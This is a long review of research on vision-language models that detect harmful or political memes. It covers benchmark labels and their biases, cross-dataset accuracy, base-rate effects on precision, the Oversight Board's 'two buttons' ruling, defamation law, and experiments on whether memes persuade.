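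With these guidelines, the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-14B on HarMeme rose from 59.6% to 83.6%. Without them, it did worse than always answering "harmless", which would score 65%. Tailored guidelines for Harm-P, Hateful Memes and two other collections added only 2 to 5 points each. More general advice written by GPT-4o added under 8 points on HarMeme. The model apparently needed information about which memes HarMeme's annotators considered harmful, and attacks on politicians were a large part of that category.

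This is weaker evidence about Trump in particular, since the guidelines also cover Biden and other politicians. The researchers also wrote the guidelines after studying the dataset's examples and annotation rules, so the improvement partly measures how well the guidelines describe the annotators' habits.

If memes about Trump got more harmful labels than memes about other politicians, that wouldn't prove the annotators were politically biased, either. He was president for the first year of the pandemic, and one of the search phrases used to collect HarMeme was "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes". If most of the attacks in the collection are on him, most of the harmful labels will be on memes about him too. To separate annotator bias from the mix of memes collected, researchers could compare the labels given to equally harsh memes about different politicians.

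Either way, the lean affects any model trained on these labels. Such a model could score well on HarMeme by flagging mockery of Trump, but on a platform it would then flag too many of his critics' jokes and miss attacks on his opponents.

### Do models judge left and right alike?

A single accuracy figure can hide a difference in how well a model recognises attacks on each party. Suppose 100 memes attack Democrats and 100 attack Republicans, and a model recognises 80 of the first group and 60 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%. A researcher who used the model to count attacks would report a third more on Democrats than on Republicans, although the true numbers were equal.

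Reporting scores separately for each party would show this gap but not its cause, because the memes about one party might be older, subtler or harder to read. A fair test needs matched pairs, in which the template, the caption and the accusation stay the same and only the politician or party changes. Facebook's Hateful Memes collection uses a similar design, with some harmless memes that differ from a hateful one only in the picture or the caption. HarMeme, HVVMemes and IRON-Meme contain memes as they were found, so scores on them can't show whether a model treats equivalent memes alike.

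Many captions make no sense with another politician's face, so researchers would probably have to start with memes that make general accusations, such as laziness, and ask supporters of both parties whether the two versions of each meme are equally harsh.

The results would be easiest to interpret for role labels. If both versions call a senator a crook, the senator is a villain in both, and a model that gives different answers is wrong at least once. Harm labels are more open to disagreement, because the same accusation may do more damage to one politician than to another. Liu and colleagues also point out that annotators' own political or cultural stance can affect what they consider harmful.

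### How its sources shape IRON-Meme

Bollici and colleagues acknowledge that IRON-Meme leans towards conservative memes, because they had trouble finding active forums for progressive or Democratic views. The choice of sources affects the labels for women most clearly. In memes from TrollXChromosomes, a Reddit forum with mainly female authors, women are labelled victims in 79% of cases and never losers. Of the 140 "loser" labels for women, 136 are on memes from the misogyny dataset MAMI.

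That last figure is less informative than the rates, because MAMI supplies 89% of all the annotations for women. Even if "loser" were equally common in every source, about 125 of the 140 cases would come from MAMI. Judging from the published percentages, roughly half of the role labels for women in MAMI memes are "loser", compared with about one in eight elsewhere.

The portrayal of feminists differs between sources in the same way. They have unfavourable roles in 91% of cases in MAMI, while memes from the women's forum portray them only as sages on the author's own side. In the climate memes, which come almost entirely from sources that favour climate action, 57% of the roles for activists are "sage" and 79% of those for sceptics are "fool". Memes from a forum of sceptics might well reverse these roles.

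As Bollici and colleagues warn, these percentages therefore can't describe how memes in general portray women or climate activists. They also affect how to read the models' scores, because the prompt in the main role test already names the group. A program that ignored the meme and always answered "fool" for climate sceptics and "villain" for capitalists would match 79% of the role labels for sceptics and 77% of those for capitalists.

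The paper's random baseline doesn't capture this, because it assigns each role at its overall frequency regardless of the group. A baseline that predicts the role from the group alone would be a fairer comparison. The VLMs weren't trained on IRON-Meme, but they may have learned the same associations from the web. If a model tends to predict that memes mock women as losers, that would raise its score on MAMI and lower it on memes from the women's forum.

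### From one collection to another

LMM-RGCL, the system that did so well on Harm-P, is based on the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows its accuracy on six collections, as reported in *Read as You See*, after training on the same collection and after training on different memes. MultiOFF contains memes about the 2016 US election, labelled as offensive or not. The last column is calculated from the label counts.

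| Test memes | Trained on the same collection (%) | Trained on different memes (%) | Always gives the commoner label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-P | 91.6 | 67.3 | 51.8 |
| Hateful Memes | 82.1 | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| PrideMM | 78.1 | 69.3 | 51.3 |
| MultiOFF | 71.1 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| HarMeme | 88.1 | 81.9 | 65.0 |
| MAMI | 79.9 | 75.6 | 50.0 |

Accuracy fell on every collection, by 4 to 24 points. The true drop for new memes is probably larger, because in the third column the system could also look up similar memes with known labels. On HarMeme, a version given a few examples instead of this lookup reached only 68.1%.

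The largest drop is on Harm-P. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't trained on the dataset, also got only 65% on it. Its general training presumably covered US politics well, so its errors more likely came from not having learned the annotators' idea of harm. *Read as You See* attributes the problem to Harm-P's vague definition of harm, which may have made the labels inconsistent. But if the labels were mostly inconsistent, systems trained on Harm-P couldn't reach 90%. The labels must follow some pattern that a model can learn from examples. That pattern could be a shared standard of harm, a set of names, or a difference in style between the harmful and harmless memes.

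Liu and colleagues tested topic changes and style changes separately. They used software to group memes by the topic of their text, and sorted them by hand into photographs, drawings and other styles. They then trained each network on 900 memes of a single topic or style. The table gives the macro-F1 of a network based on CLIP, a model that links images with text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
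|---|---|---|
| One group of topics | The same topics | 39.7 |
| One group of topics | Different topics | 43.0 |
| One group of topics | Memes without text | 29.2 |
| Drawings | Drawings | 40.0 |
| Drawings | Photographs | 28.7 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 36.0 |
| Photographs | Drawings | 26.0 |

A new style lowered scores here by 10 or 11 points, but a new topic did not lower them, perhaps because irony works in much the same way whether a meme is about refugees or the economy. On MAMI, where the labels are types of misogyny, a new topic did lower the score of the same kind of network, from 50.4 to 36.7.

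These networks are from 2022, and current VLMs were trained on far more drawings. Both groups of topics also cover the same five years, 2017 to 2021, so the test doesn't show how well a model performs on memes about new events, such as an election held after it was trained.

One response is to train on many datasets at once. In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) combined 38 public datasets in nine languages, covering 20 tasks on topics such as hate, propaganda and sarcasm. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B in several ways and averaged its macro-F1 across the datasets.

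| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.482 |
| Hateful Memes only | 0.495 |
| A separate version for each dataset | 0.580 |
| All 38 datasets together | 0.625 |

Training on Hateful Memes alone was barely better than no training, partly because most of the other datasets test different tasks and many are in other languages. There is no reason to expect a model trained only to recognise hate to get better at spotting metaphors. The result therefore doesn't show how well a hate detector works on hateful memes from another source.

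The joint model's 0.625 also doesn't show how it would do on a new collection, because its test memes come from the same 38 datasets as its training memes. Researchers could find out by training on 37 datasets, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for each dataset. Shahroor and colleagues caution that their scores may not reflect how well the model handles new meme formats, slang and symbols.

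### Old memes and rewritten captions

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a plausible worry for these benchmarks because the memes circulated online before researchers collected them, and HarMeme and Harm-P date from 2021. A model could have been trained on the gold labels themselves or on comments that explain the joke.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't seem to have memorised Harm-P's labels. If it had, it should have scored far above 65%. Old comments could still have helped it, and larger models may remember more.

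The best way to avoid testing a model on memes it saw in training is to use memes that are newer than the model. IRON-Meme includes some, because Bollici and colleagues collected its Reddit memes in April 2026, but their main results pool these with older memes. A comparison of old and new memes would have to keep the subject the same, for example by comparing results on the recent climate memes with results on those from CliME, which came out in 2025.

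Another option is to change the old memes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdamMeme*, started with memes from HarMeme, Hateful Memes and MAMI and used GPT-4o to run a test that adapts to each model:

1. GPT-4o sorts the memes by type of harm and states the false belief behind each one.
2. The model under test explains why a meme is harmful, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. A score below 4 is a failure.
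3. GPT-4o rewrites the caption to make the harm harder to see, keeping the picture and, in principle, the false belief.
4. If the model scores lower on the new version, GPT-4o finds a meme with a similar false belief and rewrites that one too.

The table gives failure rates for four of the 11 models.

| Model | All types, original memes (%) | All types, with rewritten memes added (%) | Political, original (%) | Political, with rewritten memes added (%) |
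|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (34B) | 14.6 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 18.4 | 20.6 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 30.8 |

Adding the rewritten memes raised the 11 models' failure rate by an average of 3.1 points overall and 1.4 points for political memes. The new rates still include the original memes, so the models must have failed more often on the new captions than these averages suggest.

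Some of the rise may come from the rewrites rather than the models, because rewriting a caption can remove the harm along with the obvious clues. In one example, the original caption is an explicit joke about a man abusing a goat. The new caption asks whether he is "treating" the goat, and the picture shows what could be two vets. GPT-4o lost three points for finding nothing harmful in the new version, though many people would also consider it harmless.

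GPT-4o also wrote the captions, produced the reference answers and scored the results, which may partly explain its very low failure rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Like *MemeArena*, the test can't identify a model that calls every meme harmful.

New captions make it harder for a model to rely on memory, but they don't test how it handles memes about events after its training. The pictures are old, and the captions express beliefs that the original memes already contained.

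### Memes that depend on local knowledge

VLMs did much worse on Ukrainian war memes than on translated American ones, probably in part because they lacked local knowledge. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *MemeCULT-1K*. They collected 1,000 South Asian memes in English, Bengali and Hindi, and annotators wrote a short note on each meme's cultural background. Thirteen VLMs then explained the memes with and without the notes.

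Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the explanations of nine models from 1 to 5. The table gives the average across those models.

| Language of the meme | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.78 | 3.60 |
| Hindi | 2.78 | 3.41 |
| Bengali | 2.14 | 3.28 |
| All | 2.57 | 3.43 |

The note helped most with Bengali memes, halving the gap between their scores and those of English memes. Human raters, who graded 100 memes per language, also gave every model a higher average score with the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher on Bengali memes than on English ones even without the note (3.84 and 3.70), while the smaller Gemma-3-12B scored only 1.32 on Bengali memes.

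Some of the improvement may come from models repeating the background in the note without explaining the joke. With the note, InternVL3.5-8B's explanations of English memes were closer in meaning to the human-written ones than Gemini 2.5 Flash's were, by an automatic measure of similarity, but the judge rated InternVL3.5-8B's much lower (3.33 compared with 4.21).

The models rarely erred by misreading the picture. Misreading accounted for at most 2.2% of the errors Dipto and colleagues classified for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model they analysed. Gemini's most common error on English and Hindi memes was misidentifying a person or reference. For Gemma-3-12B, the main problem in all three languages was a lack of cultural knowledge, which accounted for 63% of its errors on Bengali memes. The note corrected only about a fifth of those.

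Dipto and colleagues left out political memes, so their results don't measure how well models understand South Asian politics. Political memes may be harder, since they often depend on a recent speech or scandal. Most of the models tested are small or from 2025, and newer ones may know more about the region.

### When harmful posts are rare

About 35% of HarMeme's test memes and 48% of Harm-P's are harmful, but harmful memes make up a much smaller share of ordinary posts. Even if a detector separates harmful from harmless memes equally well in both settings, its flags can therefore be wrong far more often on a platform than on a benchmark.

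Suppose that 1% of posts on a platform are harmful, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented. Among 10,000 posts, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not harmful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged posts are harmful, so the detector's precision is about 14%. On a test set in which half the memes are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. The general formula is:

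precision = share harmful × recall / (share harmful × recall + share not harmful × false-alarm rate)

Real detectors can have higher false-alarm rates than 5%. The model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in June 2026 reached 82.0% accuracy on Hateful Memes and caught 72.9% of the hateful memes, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 12.6% of the rest. If 1% of posts were hateful and these rates held, fewer than 6% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. The share would probably be higher in practice, because some of the harmless memes in that collection are near copies of hateful ones, and a platform's ordinary posts should be easier to recognize as harmless.

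A low precision is tolerable if moderators review every flag and can handle the volume, but not if software removes posts automatically. It also distorts research. In the invented example, the detector flags 5.75% of posts, nearly six times the true share of harmful ones. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

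This gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true share. But the correction requires accurate error rates, which usually come from a benchmark. If the false-alarm rate measured on the benchmark were 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.3%, a third of the true share.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate between political sides matter for the same reason. Suppose a researcher runs the detector on 10,000 posts about each of two parties, and 1% of each set is harmful. If the false-alarm rate is 5% for one party and 6% for the other, the detector would flag 575 posts about the first and 674 about the second, a 17% difference due entirely to false alarms.

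## Can these labels show that a meme persuades or does harm?

Role labels can't show that a meme persuades or does harm. A correct "villain" label means that the meme attacks someone, but the attack may be fair, and the meme may not have convinced or harmed anyone. A few experiments have tested whether political memes influence people, and most found small or mixed effects. None appears to have tested whether memes that vilify someone persuade more than memes that don't.

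### Five steps from a portrayal to a harm

Suppose a meme calls a senator a crook, and she then loses an election. Anyone who blames the meme has to establish five things.

| Step | Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Portrayal | Does the meme show her as a villain? | Role labels, as in HVVMemes or IRON-Meme |
| Falsity or unfairness | Is the accusation false or misleading? | A check of the facts |
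| Exposure | How many people saw the meme, and who were they? | A platform's records |
| Influence | Did it change what they believed or did? | An experiment with a comparison group |
| Harm | Was she, or anyone else, worse off? | Lost votes, threats, lost work |

Role labels cover only the first step. Technique labels also describe the meme itself, since they record how it attacks. HarMeme's "harmful" label doesn't cover the last step, because its annotators judged what a meme could do or aimed to do, and nobody looked for people it had hurt. Similarly, the annotators who rated Hindi-English memes for persuasiveness were guessing at the fourth step.

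The five steps describe harm through misleading persuasion, which is only one of the worries about political memes. Other harms can occur without all five steps. A meme that ridicules a private person can hurt that person even if nobody believes it, and a true accusation can ruin someone who did little wrong.

Sharma and colleagues explain that roles matter because meme creators who want to defame a politician would depict that politician as a villain. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a meme with a villain is defamatory, because creators who want to expose real corruption would depict the politician in the same way.

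### True accusations, satire and misleading praise

A true accusation and a false one get the same role label, so even a model that assigned every label correctly couldn't tell them apart. If 30 of 100 vilifying memes made false accusations, the model would find all 100 but couldn't identify the 30.

Satire of the powerful also has villains. In one sample meme from Sharma and colleagues, the Republican Party is the villain because of its views on women, minorities and the poor, who are the victims. The party's supporters may find the meme unfair, but criticising a party for its policies is an ordinary part of politics, and a rule against memes with villains would remove this one.

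Praise can mislead without attacking anyone. If a meme credits a governor with a fall in unemployment that began before she took office, it casts her as a hero, and an annotator looking for harm would probably find none. Voters could still form a false belief about her record.

Memes that mock a group can also have effects that many people, such as public-health officials, might welcome. PsyPost's *Exposure to humorous memes about anti-vaxxers boosts intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine* describes six studies in which participants saw either control images or eight memes about vaccination, most of them sarcastic about people who oppose vaccines. Across the studies, those who saw the memes were more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated. The memes apparently influenced intentions, but the studies don't show how many participants actually got the vaccine.

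### Slander in everyday speech and in law

In law, slander means only spoken defamation, and libel is the written form, so a defamatory meme would normally be libel, though in everyday speech people call almost any damaging attack slander. The truth of a statement can decide a defamation case in both the United States and England. In the United States, a politician who sues over a meme has to prove that it makes a false statement of fact, and that whoever published it knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England, the publisher has to show that the statement is substantially true.

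The law also distinguishes statements of fact from opinions and obvious jokes. "The senator is a disgrace" is an opinion. "The senator took $50,000 from a developer" is a checkable factual claim. A drawing of the senator as a vampire feeding on taxpayers makes no literal claim. All three portray the senator as a villain, but only the second is likely to support a lawsuit.

The US Supreme Court dealt with an extremely hostile joke of this kind in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A magazine had printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell describes having sex with his mother. The court ruled that Falwell could not collect damages for the distress this caused him, because the jury had found that readers couldn't reasonably take the parody as fact.

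### An altered photograph that officials called a meme

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest. According to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), the picture was an edited version of a photograph already posted by the account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. When critics objected, a White House communications official replied that the "memes will continue".

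The problem with this post was that someone had altered the photograph, and role labels would not show that. An annotator could correctly label Levy Armstrong a villain in both pictures, or a loser in the second because the tears make her look defeated. People discovered the alteration by comparing the two posts. A vision-language model that receives only the second picture can't make that comparison, however well it interprets memes.

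David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell University, told Fortune that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to present it as a joke, presumably to protect the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. The White House's earlier posts had often been cartoonlike, so few viewers would have thought they showed real events. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House team, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme at once, but their grandparents might not, because it looks real. If Henry is right, some viewers would take the picture for a genuine photograph, which weakens the defence that it was only a joke.

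Telling viewers that AI had altered the picture might not have changed much. In two online experiments, *It Works When It Works* tested labels that disclose whether AI helped make a political image. The labels changed what people believed about how the image was made, but had no effect on whether they thought it was true or said they would engage with it.

Some fakes do damage even when viewers recognise them. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated video. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and in the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech. The researchers surveyed the participants again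 two and five days later. Recognising the deception didn't fully protect the politicians, as the title of PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* indicates. The fakes were videos with invented speech, so an edited photograph could have a smaller effect.

### The "two buttons" ruling

Another dispute was about whom a meme attacked. *"Two buttons" meme* is a 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against moderation decisions by Facebook, now Meta. The meme's template shows a sweating cartoon character who can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Facebook user in the United States had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

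Facebook removed the meme after two moderators reviewed it within a short time and each found that it broke a different rule. After the user appealed, Facebook decided the second statement was hate speech because it called Armenians criminals on the basis of their nationality and ethnicity. The company allows people to repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but it thought the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two claims.

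A majority of the Oversight Board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the meme. They read it as an attack on the Turkish government for both denying the genocide and justifying it. They based this reading on the flag, Turkey's official position, a "thinking face" emoji that the user had placed before the meme, and the template, which people usually use to expose a contradiction. In Open Forum's *Word virus*, Emily Godwin, who studies conspiracy memes at the University of Bristol, describes conspiracy communities using the same template to accuse health officials of switching between contradictory claims about vaccination.

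The minority thought the user might have meant the statements sincerely. They accepted that satire is often ambiguous but argued that its target should be clear. The majority replied, in effect, that satire loses much of its force if people have to declare what they mean. This disagreement is partly about who should bear the risk when a joke is unclear, so it is hard to settle with better evidence.

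Role labels would have been more useful here than in the White House case, because correctly naming the villain would have answered the main question in the dispute. The villain is the Turkish government on the majority's reading and the Armenians on a literal reading. A model that saw only the image would have lacked some of the majority's evidence, because the emoji was outside the image. A single gold label can also hide why a meme is ambiguous. Under the HVVMemes guidelines, an annotator who found this meme ambiguous could have labelled the entities "other", and a reader of that label would not know that the meme could be an attack on either a government or the victims of a genocide.

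### Do political memes change minds?

Experiments can test whether memes persuade or do harm by showing them to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026) did this in *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?*, with 584 Swiss people aged 18 to 30, two weeks before national votes on tobacco advertising and a tax on companies' capital. All participants read a short, neutral description of the two proposals. One group then saw two memes about one of the proposals, another saw memes about cats or YouTube advertisements, and the third saw none.

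The political memes used the Drakeposting and Distracted Boyfriend templates. One Distracted Boyfriend meme shows the Swiss Confederation as the boyfriend, turning away from protecting children from tobacco to look at tobacco advertising.

People who saw political memes rated their interest in the issue 0.35 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 than people who saw no memes, and they rated its importance 0.27 points higher. Both effects are about 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Non-political memes also raised interest, by 0.22 points, although that result was borderline statistically significant. So the political content may have raised interest by only about 0.13 points more than seeing a non-political meme did.

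Participants then chose one of four headlines to read, or none. Those who had seen political memes were no more likely to pick an article about the issue, possibly because those memes were harder to understand. Participants rated their ability to explain the political memes at an average of 3.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.79 for the other memes. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about tobacco or taxes.

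A study of this size could easily miss a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. For d = 0.28, the formula gives 200 people per group, about as many as Zerback and colleagues had. For d = 0.1, it gives 1,568. An effect of 0.1 would be hard to notice in one person, but it could matter in a close election if millions of people saw the memes.

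In *The impact of political memes*, Reddit user crazytoms2000 described their own longitudinal experiment, which measured political views. The author reported that people assigned to see left-wing or right-wing memes did not move towards the side the memes favoured. However, people who felt close to a party became more polarised when they saw memes from the opposing side. The author suggests that they were defending beliefs that mattered to them. A forum post is a limited basis for judging an experiment, and effects confined to one subgroup often fail to replicate. If this effect holds up, a meme that vilifies a politician could strengthen her supporters' loyalty.

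People's existing loyalties also affect what they believe. In *Do people believe in misleading information disseminated via memes?*, Molina presented misleading claims about crime and taxes as a meme, as plain text, or as text with an explanation. In every format, participants found claims more credible when the claims suited their political identity. The meme format therefore doesn't seem to be what made people accept them.

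Changes in opinion may not lead to changes in behaviour, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields where effects on opinion and behaviour did not always match. Its own experiments measured whether people signed real petitions, and found that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a field experiment. Neither study is about memes, but together they suggest that a meme's influence should not be estimated from one kind of outcome or one setting.

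### Do villains persuade more than heroes?

The best evidence on roles comes from tweets. Gehring and Grigoletto (2025), in *Virality*, used language models to find heroes, villains and victims in 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. Tweets with heroes got 56% more retweets than comparable neutral tweets, and tweets with villains got 152% more.

The researchers accounted for differences in author, wording and emotional tone, but they did not assign the roles at random. People may be more likely to name villains when a subject is already attracting attention. If so, some of the attention attributed to naming a villain would actually be due to the news.

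Gehring and Grigoletto also ran three experiments with a total of 3,000 people. Reading a single narrative changed participants' beliefs about its characters and affected choices that revealed their attitudes towards those characters, but it did not change support for specific policies. It also improved participants' memory of the characters and their roles, but not of the facts. If memes work in the same way, a single meme could damage a politician's reputation without changing anyone's view of her policies.

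Vilification could still matter mainly because of how far it spreads. If one message reached two and a half times as many people as another equally persuasive message, it would have two and a half times the total effect, provided the extra viewers were as open to persuasion as the first ones. That is doubtful if people mostly share attacks with those who already agree.

Some evidence suggests that hostile memes also spread further. Collier, Kim and Murray, in *The composition and amplification of mainstream political memes*, analysed 3,879 memes from partisan Facebook pages over four US election cycles, from 2016 to 2022, and found that uncivil memes got more shares. Incivility overlaps with vilification but isn't the same, because a meme can politely accuse someone of a terrible crime or crudely insult them for a minor failing.

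To isolate the effect of a role, researchers would have to change only the role. *Impact of narratives on attitudes* (2024) does this with written stories about immigrants' working lives. Its 1,502 participants in Spain and 960 in Hungary read stories that framed the immigrant as a profiteer, a victim or a hero. No experiment published by late 2026 seems to have done the same with political memes. The vaccine studies compared mostly mocking memes with control images, and the Swiss study compared political memes with jokes about cats, so they can't show whether casting someone as a villain makes a meme more persuasive.

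Studies of AI-made political images also leave this question open. *The Meme Is the Message* analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US presidential election. Whether an image was a meme predicted engagement better than whether AI had made it, although AI-made memes got some extra engagement. People may react to an image because they object to it, so engagement is poor evidence of persuasion. In *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, an AI-made video changed people's policy preferences about as much as a long text did, and slightly less than text with images, so more elaborate AI media may not persuade better.

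### For and against use in moderation

One argument for automated labelling is that there are too many memes for people to study. *Large Scale Narrative Analysis of Multimodal Memes* cites figures showing that more than a million Instagram posts a day referred to memes in 2020. Sharma and colleagues argue that memes need specialised moderation because they combine pictures and text. Human moderators also make mistakes. In the "two buttons" case, Facebook's staff disagreed about which rule the meme had broken, and the Oversight Board concluded that it hadn't broken any.

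Bollici and colleagues, by contrast, intend their dataset, IRON-Meme, only for research and do not authorise its use for automated moderation, censorship or commercial surveillance. They don't argue for this restriction in detail, but there are good reasons for it. Most of the memes in IRON-Meme have negative roles, so a filter that removed memes for portraying someone badly would delete most of the collection. Platforms' rules also depend on things that the labels leave out. Under Facebook's hate-speech policy, for example, it mattered whether a post attacked people for a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, and whether the user was repeating a statement in order to condemn it. A platform would also face a high share of false alarms when harmful posts are rare, and its model might treat memes about one party more harshly.

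Using a model to help human reviewers is more defensible. Its output could give a hurried moderator a reading to consider, such as that a meme may be attacking the Turkish government rather than Armenians, along with an explanation of how the template usually works. A confident explanation of only the literal reading would do more harm than good, because it would give the moderator an extra reason to make the wrong decision. Showing both readings would be safer than showing only the one with the higher score.

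The Oversight Board recommended changes that would help reviewers more directly. It wanted moderators to have enough time to assess satire and access to staff with local knowledge. It also wanted users to be able to say in an appeal that a post was satire or condemned hatred, and people to review those appeals first. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content* reported that Facebook agreed to add its satire exception to its public rules. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) also discusses the case. A user's explanation isn't always honest, but it is evidence about intent that no model can extract from the image.

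Media literacy is a less risky use, because readers can ignore a bad explanation and nobody's post gets removed. In *Word virus*, Godwin advises people to look for a meme's hidden message and unstated assumptions before they share it. A model that explains who the meme portrays as the villain and why could help with both. She also advises them to find out who is behind a meme and who benefits from it, which usually requires information from outside the image.

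Godwin argues that conspiracy memes "actively shaped and intensified" people's beliefs during the pandemic. She analyzed hundreds of memes from Reddit communities and found that they repeatedly portrayed believers as enlightened and the public as mindless. However, the people who shared the memes may already have believed the conspiracy theories. Her claim may be right, but establishing it would require evidence about the readers, such as their views before and after they joined these communities.

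### Studying thousands of memes at once

Researchers who want to know how memes portray a party don't need every label to be right, as long as the errors don't distort the totals. Bollici and colleagues intend IRON-Meme for this kind of work, and *Large Scale Narrative Analysis of Multimodal Memes* automates a version of it with a system called MemeTT.

MemeTT first uses celebrity-recognition software to identify public figures. A vision-language model then describes each meme and infers its target, the aspect of the target it comments on, the opinion expressed about that aspect, and whether the sentiment is positive, neutral or negative. Another program groups similar answers, and a language model names the groups. This produces sentences that each summarise many memes. One sentence, produced from a pool of memes that included HarMeme's COVID-19 collection, describes the memes as negative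 about working from home because it is impractical for many professions.

*Large Scale Narrative Analysis of Multimodal Memes* reports tests in which even the best models had more trouble with opinions and sentiment than with targets and aspects. A count of memes that mention vaccine mandates should therefore be more reliable than a count of memes that oppose them.

Whether sentiment errors matter depends on how they are distributed. Suppose that 70% of the memes about party A and 60% of those about party B are negative, and that a model misclassifies the sentiment of 20% of memes, regardless of party or true sentiment. It would label 62% of the memes about A as negative (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30) and 56% of those about B. The errors would shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 6, but the model would still correctly show that party A has the larger share of negative memes.

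Errors that fall more heavily on one party are worse, because they can create a false gap between the parties. Collecting more memes would reduce random variation but not the false gap, so a larger study would make the wrong answer look more certain. Errors can also create a false trend over time. If meme makers became more ironic during a campaign and the model mistook irony for praise, hostility would appear to fall even though it had stayed constant.

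The way researchers collect memes can mislead them even if the model makes no errors. MemeTT's designers present it as a source of insight into public sentiment for policymakers, government agencies and campaign strategists. They list working from home among the prominent topics it found in HarMeme, but the topic was prominent partly because HarMeme's creators had searched for memes about it. The people who make memes also aren't a representative sample of the public.

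Researchers can look for uneven errors by hand-labelling a random sample of memes about each party and from each period, then comparing the model's error rates across parties and periods.
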